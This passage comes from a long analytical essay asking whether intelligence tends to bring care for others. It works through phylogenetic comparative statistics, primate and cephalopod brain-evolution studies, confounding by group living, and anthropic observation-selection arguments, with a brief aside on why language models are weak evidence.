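He also described a cruder alternative, which a student suggested after a talk. A researcher picks pairs of close relatives that share no branch with any other pair (two seals, two whales, two bats, two deer) and counts how often the traits differ in the same direction. For intelligence and giving, one would count the pairs in which the cleverer species is also the more generous one. Six out of six would be significant at the usual 5 percent level, since six fair coins all land the same way about 3 percent of the time, but five out of five would not. A study of tarantulas and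 their relatives, *Correlation with a limited set of behavioral niches explains the convergence*, used paired comparisons as an initial screen. For each comparison, it used 1,000 different pairings of the spiders and kept the least favourable result. The experiments on primates, crows and parrots contain too few suitable pairs for anything similar.

### Changes that happened once

Independent contrasts work under ordinary drift but not when there is a single large jump. *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* (Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell, 2018) showed this by simulating a version of Felsenstein's worst case. Two traits drifted independently over a tree with two groups of species, and both shifted suddenly on the branch leading to one group. The sizes of the two shifts were unrelated. As the shifts got larger, a rapidly growing share of the simulations produced a significant relationship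 between the traits, even after the correction for ancestry.

The four-species example can show why. If the two ancestors differed by 40 points in both traits instead of 8, the last contrast would become +10 and +10, and the correlation would rise from 0.14 to 0.94. The two pairs would be unchanged, with the cleverer species still giving less in each, but one event on one branch would outweigh them. Careful researchers look for such outliers and drop them, but Uyeda and colleagues note that not everyone does.

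Burkart and colleagues' finding about infant care may have some of this weakness, since only one primate lineage besides humans evolved extensive shared care.

The problem is worse for traits that are either present or absent. All mammals make milk and have a set of tiny bones in the middle ear. Both traits arose on the branch leading to mammals, and no other animals have them. In 2015, the biologists Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed that standard tests yield a statistically significant evolutionary link between traits like these, although few people think milk production and ear bones are closely related.

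Uyeda and colleagues worked out where the significance comes from. Suppose the tree's branches have total length T, and both traits appeared on a branch of length t. If each trait arose once and independently, the chance that both arose on that branch is (t/T)². If they always arise together, the chance is t/T, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a link is T/t. If the branch makes up 1 percent of the total length, the ratio is 100. Adding species that have neither trait until the total length doubles raises the ratio to 200, though neither trait has arisen a second time.

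Some of that evidence is real, because two traits picked at random would rarely have arisen on the same branch. But Maddison and FitzJohn objected that researchers do not pick traits at random. They tend to study the features that make a group distinctive, and by definition those all arose on the same branch.

Human-level intelligence evolved once, on the branch that separates humans from chimpanzees. Whatever is special about human morality arose on the same branch, as did upright walking, cooking and the chin. The T/t calculation therefore supports a link between intelligence and morality just as strongly as one between intelligence and chins. People ask about the first link and not the second because they already have a reason to think it plausible. Most of the support comes from that reason, and the coincidence adds little, however many monkeys are measured.

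It is also hard to estimate the size of a change that happened only once. Three of Ané's 25 plants belong to a family of parasites with gigantic flowers. The effective sample size for estimating the jump on the branch leading to them is 2.72, and she concluded that only large jumps are likely to be detectable.

Uyeda and colleagues offer a partial remedy. An earlier study of 22 lizards had concluded that the way a species escapes predators shapes its muscle fibres. Much of the support came from horned lizards, an unusual group that could differ from the rest for many reasons. Uyeda and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for both an effect of escape behaviour and unexplained one-off shifts. Escape behaviour still explained some of the differences in muscle fibres, but less than the original analysis had suggested. Someone testing the link between intelligence and care could give humans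 their own shift in the same way and see how much of the relationship remains among the other animals.

### Counting the origins of clever minds

If one-off changes are weak evidence, a claim about minds needs repeated ones. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, provides them. It also partly reduces the bias that arises when observers look back on their own ancestry. The number of times complex cognition has evolved depends on the bar. If the bar is language and rockets, only one lineage passes. At the level of a chimpanzee or a crow, a reasonable list has six: great apes (humans included), whales and dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses. A slightly lower bar would add capuchin monkeys and perhaps honeybees. If the bar is merely learning from experience, so many animals pass that their common ancestor may have passed too, and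 the count could drop back to one.

The number of independent cases also depends on what the ancestors were like, and nobody can test them. Crows and parrots belong to neighbouring branches of the bird family tree that split roughly 60 million years ago. Their cleverness arose twice if their common ancestor was an ordinary bird, but only once if that ancestor was already clever and many of its descendants lost the trait. Felsenstein warned that reconstructions that look for the fewest changes are biased. When two sister lineages change in parallel, the method shows a single change in their ancestor, so it will tend to undercount origins among close relatives.

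The six lineages are not fully independent either. Assuming the trait drifts, the general formula uses the dates of their common ancestors to give an effective sample size of about 2.45. Splitting the great apes into humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans increases the count to nine but raises the effective sample size by only about a thousandth of a case. A trait that evolves quickly would bring the effective sample size closer to six, so 2.45 is a pessimistic estimate.

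Intelligence and care may also have different histories. The last common ancestor of apes, whales and elephants already nursed its young. If the wider kindness of these animals grew out of a mother's attachment to her infant, then the basis of care evolved once, before great intelligence evolved separately in each of the three lineages. In that case, the three lineages could not show that intelligence creates care. Mice descend from the same ancestor and also nurse their young, but they are not especially clever. Crows and parrots are a better test, because birds evolved the habit of feeding their chicks separately from the evolution of milk, but their ancestors also had this habit long before crows and parrots became clever.

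Octopuses and vertebrates both descend from a wormlike animal that already had neurons, and both use dopamine and serotonin to carry signals between neurons. Octopuses also have molecules related to oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between a mammal mother and her young. So even octopus intelligence, the most independent case available, is built from inherited parts. If some feature of minds depends on those parts, all six lineages will have it, but a mind made of something else may not.

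Large language models have no neurons and no mammalian ancestor, but they are poor candidates for the outside case that the sample lacks, because they learn to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. That writing includes a great deal of kindness, apology and moral argument, and companies then train the models further to be helpful. In terms of ancestry, they resemble a branch that split from the human lineage very recently. If the correlation with humans were 0.9, humans and one such model together would count as about 1.05 independent cases. Models from different companies are also closely related to one another, because they learn from much the same text. We would expect a language model to be considerate whether intelligence brings kindness or the model merely copies the manners of its sources, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An equally capable system that was considerate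 despite having learned nothing from people would be much stronger evidence.

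## Shared social life as a common cause of intelligence and prosociality

Apes, dolphins, elephants, crows and parrots evolved their intelligence separately, but nearly all of them live in groups. Group living could explain both their intelligence and their care for others, without either trait causing the other.

On this account, group living affects both intelligence and prosocial drives, which creates a correlation between them although neither causes the other. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder.

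An invented example with 200 species, half of them social and half solitary, shows the effect.

| | Clever species | Caring among the clever | Other species | Caring among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Solitary | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| All | 70 | 49 (70%) | 130 | 41 (32%) |

Across all the species, clever ones are more than twice as likely to be caring. Among social species alone, or solitary species alone, intelligence makes no difference to how likely a species is to be caring. The overall correlation arises because 60 of the 70 clever species are social, compared with 40 of the 130 others. Someone who knew only the overall figures would give a new clever mind a 70 percent chance of being caring, but if that mind had no social past, the right figure would be 10 percent. Correcting for shared ancestry wouldn't remove the correlation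 if each species evolved group life separately.

The explanation requires that social life promote both intelligence and care for others. The giving tests on primates and, less securely, crows support the link to care, since breeding habits and shared infant care predicted giving better than brain size did. Researchers have long disputed the link to intelligence.

### The social brain hypothesis

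According to the social brain hypothesis of the Oxford psychologist Robin Dunbar, primates evolved large brains to cope with life in stable groups. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) describe the demands of this life in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. In larger groups, animals compete more for each patch of food and travel farther to find enough. They also get hungry and tired at different times, so the group tends to drift apart. Staying together takes alliances, tolerance and restraint, all of which require an animal to keep track of its companions.

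Dunbar's early evidence came in 1992, when he found that primates in larger groups had higher neocortex ratios. The ratio is the size of the neocortex, a region involved in learning and memory, divided by the size of the rest of the brain. The share of fruit in the diet made no difference to the ratio.

The anthropologist Alex DeCasien retested the social brain hypothesis after noticing a conflict between two studies that each claimed to support it. As she recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, one had found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where several males and females mate with one another. DeCasien, James Higham and Scott Williams published their own test in 2017. It covered 144 species, while none of the earlier tests listed by Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size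 Evolution*, covered more than 45. The team controlled for body size and ancestry, then compared diet with group size, social system and mating system as explanations for brain size. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, and none of the social measures explained the differences in brain size.

DeCasien offers two reasons why fruit might matter. It is scattered in space and time and often has to be extracted from a tough skin, which could favor intelligence. It also supplies more energy than leaves, which could fuel a larger brain.

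Shultz and Dunbar reject the diet data, which they say conflict with other published figures and use inconsistent categories. They also think total brain size is too crude a measure. In their analysis, neocortex size predicted group size, while the size of the rest of the brain predicted ecological traits. Grabowski and colleagues object to the 2017 study's assumption that a species adapts at once to its current way of life. Their model let brain size move gradually towards a level suited to each species' diet and social life. Across 128 species, more complex social lives went with larger brains, and a switch to eating leaves went with smaller ones. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 percent of the variation in brain size that remained after allowing for body size.

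These disagreements are typical of the field. *Whatever you want* (2019) concludes that inconsistent results are "the rule, not the exception" in the study of primate brain evolution. It also notes that larger brains could have led to changes in diet, since a brain that grew for some other reason would need richer food.

Evidence from other animals is also mixed. Among carnivores, an apparent link between sociality and brain size disappeared when researchers left out the dog family. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* notes that bears and the weasel family are largely asocial yet have relatively large brains, but it also found that more social carnivores had a relatively larger cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex.

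If social life had only a weak effect on intelligence, confounding would explain less of the correlation between intelligence and care. Suppose that 40 percent of social species and 30 percent of solitary ones are clever, and that care still depends only on social life, as in the table. Then 50 percent of clever species and 42 percent of the others are caring, a gap of 8 points instead of 38. The critics' explanation of the correlation therefore depends on the hypothesis that social life promotes intelligence, and tests of that hypothesis conflict. Their objection to the claim that most intelligent minds are caring is stronger, because a sample containing only social species would put the proportion of caring minds at 80 percent even if group living did nothing for intelligence.

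"Social life" may also cover two different things. Shultz and Dunbar recorded which of 11 behaviours occur in 68 primate genera and looked for clusters. Tool use, innovation, social learning, deception, alliances and policing tended to occur together. Care by fathers and helpers clustered separately, with cooperative breeding and joint defence of territory. Shared infant care, which predicted giving, belongs to this second cluster, so the kind of social life that goes with cleverness in primates may be largely separate from the kind that goes with generosity. That would weaken the confounding explanation, but it would not support the claim that clever animals are kind.

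### Self-control in 36 species

Brain size is only a stand-in for intelligence, so Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested behaviour directly. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the two problems they gave to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched an experimenter move it. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food. The experimenters then switched to a transparent cylinder, and reaching straight for the visible food counted as an error.

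Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but group size did not predict the scores.

Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, argue that the moved-food task and the cylinder task measure different skills. In 14 primate species, scores on the moved-food task clustered with group size and the distance travelled each day, while scores on the cylinder task clustered mainly with fruit in the diet. If they are right, combining the tasks could have hidden a link with social life.

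They did not correct for ancestry, because earlier analyses had found that correcting made no difference, and averaging the species within each genus gave similar results. But averaging within genera can't correct for a much older split, such as the one between lemurs and the monkeys and apes in the sample. Lemurs did poorly and have simpler social lives, so this one split could account for much of the correlation, as in Felsenstein's example of two clouds of points.

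Brain volume does not reliably predict performance either. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do as well as great apes on the cylinder task, though their brains are far smaller. The link between varied diets and better performance can also reverse within a species. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a study in which the pheasants that did worst had the most varied diets.

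Self-control also makes kindness harder to measure, because an animal that can resist grabbing food may seem considerate regardless of how it feels about its companions.

### Cephalopods

Many cephalopods, a group made up mostly of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, are clever without being social. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) describes animals that solve problems, navigate and, in some species, use tools. Most live short, solitary lives and die after breeding once. They give their young little or no care, so a young octopus has no parent to learn from. At least 21 of the 79 species in the study sometimes eat their own kind.

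Basava and colleagues started from a mathematical model in which a bigger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge. Under most conditions, the simulated animals learned mainly by trial and error. They could still evolve larger brains if their environment was rich enough to make this learning worthwhile. The researchers call this the asocial brain hypothesis, which predicts larger brains in richer habitats and little or no relation between brain size and social life, or even a negative one.

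To test it, they collected data on all 79 species for which adult brain measurements exist and corrected for body size and ancestry. Species living on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied than in open water, had larger brains. This effect was about two-thirds as large as that of body size. Social species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, by 0.26 standard deviations, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.60 smaller to 0.17 larger, so there may be no difference. The estimate was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone, so it was not due to the large-brained, solitary octopuses. However, eleven species that live alone but tolerate company had somewhat larger brains, though this group is small and varied.

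The 79 species are about a tenth of living cephalopods, and the data can't show why brain size and habitat are correlated. Rich habitats may select for larger brains, larger brains may let animals exploit rich habitats, or both may depend on some third trait. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* mentions two other proposed causes of cephalopod intelligence, the loss of the external shell and the evolution of sharp eyesight, and none of these explanations requires social life.

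Clever, solitary animals help show whether intelligence or social life explains kindness, because the two explanations predict different things about them. Suppose the first predicts that 80 percent of clever species are caring, however they live, and the second predicts that 80 percent of social species and 10 percent of solitary ones are caring, however clever they are. Another caring dolphin species would be equally likely under both explanations, so it wouldn't favour either. A clever, solitary lineage would have a 20 percent chance of lacking care under the first and a 90 percent chance under the second, so finding one without care would favour social life by a ratio of 4.5. Cephalopods probably count as only one such case, because closely related cephalopods tend to have similar social habits.

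That ratio assumes that octopuses lack prosocial drives. Many octopus mothers guard their eggs until they hatch and then die, which is a kind of care, though a narrow one. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns against projecting features of human minds onto animals with very different bodies, and uses cephalopods as its example. Any concern an octopus had for another might not look like comforting or sharing food. Still, cannibalism among octopuses is hard to interpret as concern that we fail to recognize.

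### Conditions that all evolved minds share

Group living varies between species, so researchers can compare animals that live in groups with animals that don't. But evolved minds also share conditions that hardly vary. They are mortal and come from lineages that survived by reproducing, so selection favours parents that protect their young wherever protection makes the young more likely to survive. They also have relatives, and under Hamilton's rule selection can favour costly help only between relatives.

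Evolved minds also run on scarce energy. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the brain uses about 20 percent of a resting adult's energy and up to 66 percent of a resting child's. Other people must feed a child with such a brain for years, so high intelligence in humans depends on care. A mind that did not have to grow up on a limited food supply would not need such care.

Evolved minds mostly live among rivals of similar strength. Suppose two animals find food worth 10 units. If they are evenly matched, each wins half of their fights and loses 6 units to injuries in every fight. Fighting then brings each an average of 5 − 6 = −1, while sharing brings 5. An animal that wins 95 percent of its fights and loses only 1 unit to injuries in each can expect 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 from fighting, so it does better to take the food. Selection could therefore produce a preference for sharing among evenly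 matched animals that it would not produce among unequal ones.

Octopuses live under all of these conditions but show little care, so the conditions are not enough to produce care. Comparisons between animals can't show whether any of the conditions is necessary, because no group of immortal or kinless species exists to compare with the rest.

### Social life as a link in the chain

Defenders of the inference can reply that octopuses are an exception and that social life is the normal route to high intelligence. On this view, group living is a link in the causal chain, so dividing species into social and solitary ones is a mistake. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs would be the same kind of mistake, since lung damage is one of the ways smoking kills.

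The reply depends on the causal order. If group living produces intelligence and intelligence then produces care, comparing only social species would not hide the effect, because the more intelligent ones would still be kinder than the less intelligent ones. Burkart and colleagues compared primates that nearly all live in groups, and the species with bigger brains gave less to others.

The smoking comparison fits only if intelligence produces group living, which then produces care. Some evidence supports this order. DeCasien's account suggests that in humans selection for technical skill may have come first, and that the enlarged brain was later put to social use. Dunbar and Shultz tested whether one variable acts through another, and the results favoured a model in which self-control determines group size, which determines how far the group travels each day. But a model in which group size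 affects both self-control and travel distance predicts the same pattern of correlations, so data of this kind can't establish whether self-control affects group size or the reverse.

The causes may also go back further than social life. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), Dunbar compared pairs of related primates and found that relative brain size tended to differ when one of the pair spent more time on the ground, where predators are a greater danger. He takes this as a sign that predators helped trigger brain growth, with large groups serving as a defence. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes another proposal, the domestication hypothesis, in which selection for lower aggression in dogs and wild bonobos also changed how they think. If gentleness led to intelligence in this way, a mind that became intelligent by another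 route need not be gentle.

If intelligence leads to care through group living, we can infer care from intelligence only in minds that have a reason to live in groups. The inference would still be a reasonable guess about evolved minds elsewhere, since most of them might have had such a reason.

Better evidence could come from solitary animals. If intelligence produces care directly, more intelligent species of bear or octopus should be kinder than their less intelligent relatives. If intelligence instead produces care by leading animals to live in groups, dated family trees should show that brains grew before groups did in many separate lineages.

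Comparing members of the same species also helps, because they share most of their ancestry. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, review evidence that Australian magpies in larger groups do better on cognitive tests. This supports the idea that social life promotes intelligence, though cleverer birds might also be better at keeping a large group together. An experiment could settle the direction of causation by randomly assigning young birds to large or small groups and later testing their problem-solving and generosity. A second experiment could breed birds for problem-solving over many generations while keeping group size fixed. If the cleverer line became no more generous, that would be strong evidence against a direct effect of intelligence on care.

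## Observation selection: why observers are bound to find certain traits in their own ancestry

Most comparisons of evolved minds include humans, the one species in them that no researcher chose. Someone who studies ravens could have studied jays instead, but anyone who asks whether intelligence brings kindness must come from an intelligent species. Some facts about human origins would therefore be true of any species able to investigate the question, however unusual those facts are among minds in general.

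The resulting bias is an observation selection effect, which arises because only some kinds of history contain anyone to observe them.

### What observers can learn from their own existence

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compares the effect to a mousetrap too small for rats. Catching a mouse in it does not show whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn, so the trap misleads in the same way as Eddington's net.

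Carter applies this to the question of whether life is common or rare on habitable planets. The evidence is that life exists on the only plainly habitable planet anyone has examined. Suppose that half of all habitable planets have life if it is common, and one in a billion if it is rare. If astronomers found life on a distant habitable planet picked at random, the likelihood ratio would be 500 million to 1 in favour of the theory that life is common. But nobody picked Earth at random. The first planet that living things examine is their own, so finding life there has a probability of 1 on both theories, and the observation has, in Carter's words, "no discriminating power at all".

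Asking more observers about their ancestry would not remove the selection effect. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, imagines a surveyor who telepathically asks every intelligent species in the universe whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They all answer yes. These answers don't show how often intelligence evolves unless the surveyor also knows how many species replied and how many planets there are.

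Suppose a surveyor could question many intelligent species. If they all reported living on Earth-like planets, that would suggest that intelligence rarely evolves on other kinds of planet. If they all said that their members care for one another, that would show that observers nearly always come from caring species. But it would not show whether uncaring species rarely become intelligent, or do become intelligent but rarely reach the point where they could answer a survey.

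Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, raise this problem for the popular argument that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. They compare a scenario in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10^1000 does. In both, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors. The physicist Don Page (2007), in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, suggests that some steps in our ancestry may be so rare that they happened nowhere else in the observable universe. Our own history would look the same whether those steps were rare or common.

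Our existence counts against any hypothesis on which there would probably be no observers anywhere. Suppose the universe has 10^22 habitable planets. If intelligence arises on 1 in 10^15 of them, about ten million planets have observers, so it is no surprise that some exist. If the chance on each planet is 1 in 10^30, the probability that even one planet has observers is about 1 in 100 million, so our existence is strong evidence against that figure.

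The philosophers Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White have argued that our existence shows more than this. They say the fact to explain is that intelligent life evolved on this planet in particular, which is more probable if intelligence is common. Bostrom rejects this on the grounds that people single out this planet only because they evolved on it, so they could never have singled out one without intelligent life.

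### Two rules for reasoning about oneself

Observers who use facts about themselves as evidence need a rule for working out how probable those facts were. Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption is that observers should reason as if each were a random sample from all the observers in a certain population, called their reference class.

He supports it with the example of a dungeon with 90 blue cells and 10 red ones, each holding one prisoner. The prisoners know this but can't see the colour of their own cells. Each prisoner should be 90 percent confident of being in a blue cell, and if they all bet on blue, 90 of them will win. This reasoning is sensible even if the cells weren't assigned by lottery.

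Shulman and Bostrom use a case they call God's Coin Toss to show how the rule handles evidence. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates 10 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the set-up, but nobody can see into the other rooms. One woman discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

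Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she considers heads and tails equally likely before she learns her room number. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are. Her room number is therefore 100 times more probable under heads, and she should assign heads a probability of 100/101, about 99 percent.

The rival approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, under which observers should, given that they exist, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do. Before the woman learns her room number, she should therefore think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number then shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100, so she should end up thinking heads and tails equally likely.

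| Rule | Odds before she learns her room | Odds after she learns it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling alone | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 for heads |
| With Self-Indication added | 100 to 1 for tails | 1 to 1 |

The Self-Sampling result depends on the reference class. If the class contained only people who know that they are in the first ten rooms, being in one of those rooms would be certain under both outcomes, and the probability of heads would stay at one half. With Self-Indication added, the choice of class hardly matters, because a larger class has more observers but makes the woman's situation rarer within it, and the two effects cancel.

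Both rules have defenders. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, illustrates the appeal of Self-Indication with a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one number from the telephone directory on heads, or 100 numbers on tails. Someone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. Existing is supposed to be like getting the call. The comparison is imperfect because people who don't get a call can notice that the phone didn't ring, but nobody can notice that they don't exist.

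Bostrom argues against Self-Indication with the story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Most people think the physicists should run the experiment.

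Estimates of how easily intelligence evolves depend heavily on the choice of rule. Under Self-Sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved does not help us tell whether intelligence evolves easily. Under Self-Indication, the same fact favours easy evolution by as much as 10^1000 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable, someone using Self-Indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. However, intelligence can't evolve so easily that it appears early everywhere, because humans appeared late in Earth's history and there is no sign of other civilisations.

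### Traits that observers need and traits they don't

Under Self-Sampling, observers can still learn from features of their planet that they could have existed without. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to navigate by sound. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent of planets with observers like us and that it exists on all of them. The presence of echolocating animals on Earth has a probability of 0.01 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second, so the second is now 100 times as likely as the first. For intelligence, the ratio stays at 1 to 1, because every planet with observers has intelligence by definition.

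How much a trait can reveal depends on whether observers could have existed without it. People would still exist if bats had never evolved, or if bats navigated by smell instead of echolocation. Whether a trait arose in the observers' own ancestors is a good but imperfect guide to this. For example, humans couldn't exist without the oxygen produced by photosynthesis, which evolved outside the human line. The human chin did evolve on our own line, but observers could presumably have existed without it.

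Carter expects eyes to evolve quickly, because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. Wings evolved in only a few separate lineages, which suggests that they are harder to evolve. He adds that our ancestors apparently didn't need wings to reach our present stage. The small number of origins is therefore a fairer measure of how hard wings are to evolve than it would be if our ancestors had needed to fly.

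The 100 to 1 ratio also assumes that someone chose to ask about echolocation before finding out that Earth has it. Page recommends, as a general principle, settling the set of alternatives to which theories assign probabilities before making the observation that tests the theories. Suppose there are 100 exotic abilities, each of which evolves independently on 1 percent of planets. A given planet then has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of having at least one of them. Inhabitants who notice their one exotic ability and calculate how improbable it was would wrongly conclude that it must be common. People can make the same mistake about human kindness, since they choose to ask about it partly because they have it and value it.

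### Extending the argument to prosocial drives

Shulman and Bostrom discuss only how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, not motives. Applying their method to prosocial drives therefore goes beyond their claims, and the numbers have to be invented.

One hypothesis is that 95 percent of intelligent lineages have prosocial drives, and another is that 5 percent do. If observers can come from any intelligent lineage, a randomly drawn lineage of observers would have a 95 percent chance of being prosocial under the first hypothesis and a 5 percent chance under the second. Humans have such drives, which favours the first hypothesis by 19 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should now be 95 percent confident in it.

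The calculation changes if only prosocial lineages yield observers. The other intelligent lineages might, for example, live and hunt alone and never pool what they know about other minds. All observers would then be prosocial under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio would be 1, and someone who started with even odds would still have them. If the other lineages do yield observers, but less often, the ratio is between 1 and 19.

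Even a single lineage can shift the odds a long way if the hypotheses assign it very different probabilities. Bostrom made this point about single observations when Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected to the small sample in a related argument. But the 19 to 1 comes partly from considering only two extreme hypotheses. If every proportion from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at the start, one prosocial lineage raises the expected proportion from 50 percent to 67 percent, whereas with the complete filter it stays at 50 percent.

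Someone who accepts Self-Indication can still treat the human case as evidence despite the filter. Suppose there are 100 intelligent lineages, and compare the hypothesis that 95 percent of them are prosocial with the hypothesis that 5 percent are. Self-Indication favours the first by 19 to 1 because it implies more observers like us, even if the uncaring lineages never yield observers. But this is evidence about the number of prosocial lineages, and the dispute is about their proportion. If there are 1,900 intelligent lineages on the 5 percent hypothesis, 95 of them are prosocial on that hypothesis too, and the human case favours neither.

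| Likelihood ratio from the human case, in favour of 95 percent | Equally many intelligent lineages on both hypotheses | 19 times as many on the 5 percent hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling, any intelligent lineage yields observers | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Self-Sampling, only prosocial lineages do | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| With Self-Indication added, in either case | 19 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The objection therefore works best under Self-Sampling, and even then it depends on the empirical claim that observers need prosocial drives. Observers need intelligence by definition, but critics have to show that some mechanism stops a clever but uncaring lineage from producing anyone who studies minds. The obvious candidate is cumulative culture, the build-up of socially learned knowledge over generations.

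Such a mechanism might also account for only some kinds of kindness. Perhaps a species can produce scientists only if parents feed their children for years and adults tolerate their neighbours. It is less obvious that its members must also give blood to strangers or rescue stranded whales. If observers can evolve without these wider sympathies, the sympathies are more like echolocation and would be some evidence about minds in general. If they come automatically with the attachments that observers need, they would add no evidence.

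### Evidence from outside the human line

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the selection effect guarantees only one origin of intelligence, the one in the observers' own ancestry. Humans could have evolved even if octopuses had never become clever. The separate appearance of memory, learning and tool use in octopuses, crows and elephants is therefore evidence that such abilities are not extraordinarily hard to evolve from an animal with simple nerves.

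The same test works for drives. To guard against observation selection, a sample can leave out humans and include only animals whose relevant traits arose after their line split from ours. A crow that feeds its companions and an octopus that feeds no others are both still evidence, since humans would have evolved either way. If the 95 and 5 percent hypotheses apply to animals as clever as octopuses, and octopuses lack prosocial drives, then octopuses favour the 5 percent hypothesis by 19 to 1, regardless of which lineages produce observers. Helpful parrots and elephants favour the 95 percent hypothesis, but shared ancestry and group living make them weaker evidence than their number suggests.

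Leaving out humans removes the only example of human-level intelligence. The remaining animals show how caring minds of about a crow's ability are, but the pattern may not hold at higher levels. These animals are also still partly subject to the selection effect.

Earth may be unusual. Observers must come from a planet whose physics, geology and history allowed them to evolve, and every other animal on that planet benefits from the same conditions. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this matters much for building AI, since engineers needn't reproduce a planet's geology. It matters more for inferring which drives minds tend to have. Suppose that 1 planet in 1,000 has predators and food supplies that favor group living, and that observers evolve only on those planets. They would find sociable animals everywhere they looked, even in lineages unrelated to their own, while the clever animals on the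 other 999 planets lived alone. A single event can have the same effect. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago removed the large dinosaurs and opened the way for mammals and modern birds, so the rise of elephants and crows may be partly due to an accident that humans also needed.

All these animals also inherited neurons and other features from a common ancestor, and since we exist, we may have been bound to find some of those features in our ancestry. Shared inheritance can be hard to notice. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, yet all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and many share control genes such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure mechanism of the same age could have been essential to the later intelligence of both octopuses and humans, and could have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

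They also describe how an early design could block its rivals. Suppose that nervous systems evolve easily, but only a few kinds can grow into human-level brains, and whichever kind appears first takes over the available niches. Most planets would then be stuck with a poor kind, and observers would exist only on planets that started with a good one. If the good kind also made it easy for animals to form attachments, every clever animal on those planets would inherit that tendency, and comparing octopuses with crows would never reveal that it came from their shared starting point.

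The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from reaching it. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, including, in Shulman and Bostrom's account, those of all other hominids. If this is what usually happens, most civilisations will find no equals on their own planet, even where human-level intelligence evolves easily. If five lineages on a planet could have reached that level, the first to do so would find only itself there, and couldn't compare its motives with those the other four would have had. Neanderthals, the nearest human example, left bones and tools, but we can't test their minds. Shulman and Bostrom allow an exception for intelligent animals that can't manipulate the world well enough to build technology, perhaps including whales and dolphins.

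### The speed of human evolution

Human cooperation far exceeds that of chimpanzees, and the difference arose in the short time since the two lines split. This rapid change doesn't show that such cooperation was easy to evolve if observers needed it to exist, because they would then find it in their own ancestry however unlikely it was.

Bostrom explains why with the example of a suitor who must pick five combination locks by trial and error within an hour or be beheaded. The locks take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours on average, so nearly every suitor dies. The survivor in the example takes about 21 seconds and 6 minutes on the two easiest locks, and 15, 17 and 19 minutes on the others. These times don't show which lock normally takes an hour and which takes 100. Even a lock that took a million years on average would show a time of 12 to 18 minutes in the successful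 runs, because suitors who took much longer did not survive to report their times.

Successful runs do give some evidence about the number of hard locks, because each hard lock and the time left at the end tend to take up similar shares of the hour. Shulman and Bostrom apply this to Earth, using calculations by Carter and the economist Robin Hanson. A hard step in evolution is one that would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Earth has at most a little over a billion habitable years left, so its hard steps should also be about that far apart. With seven such steps, only 21 percent of planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

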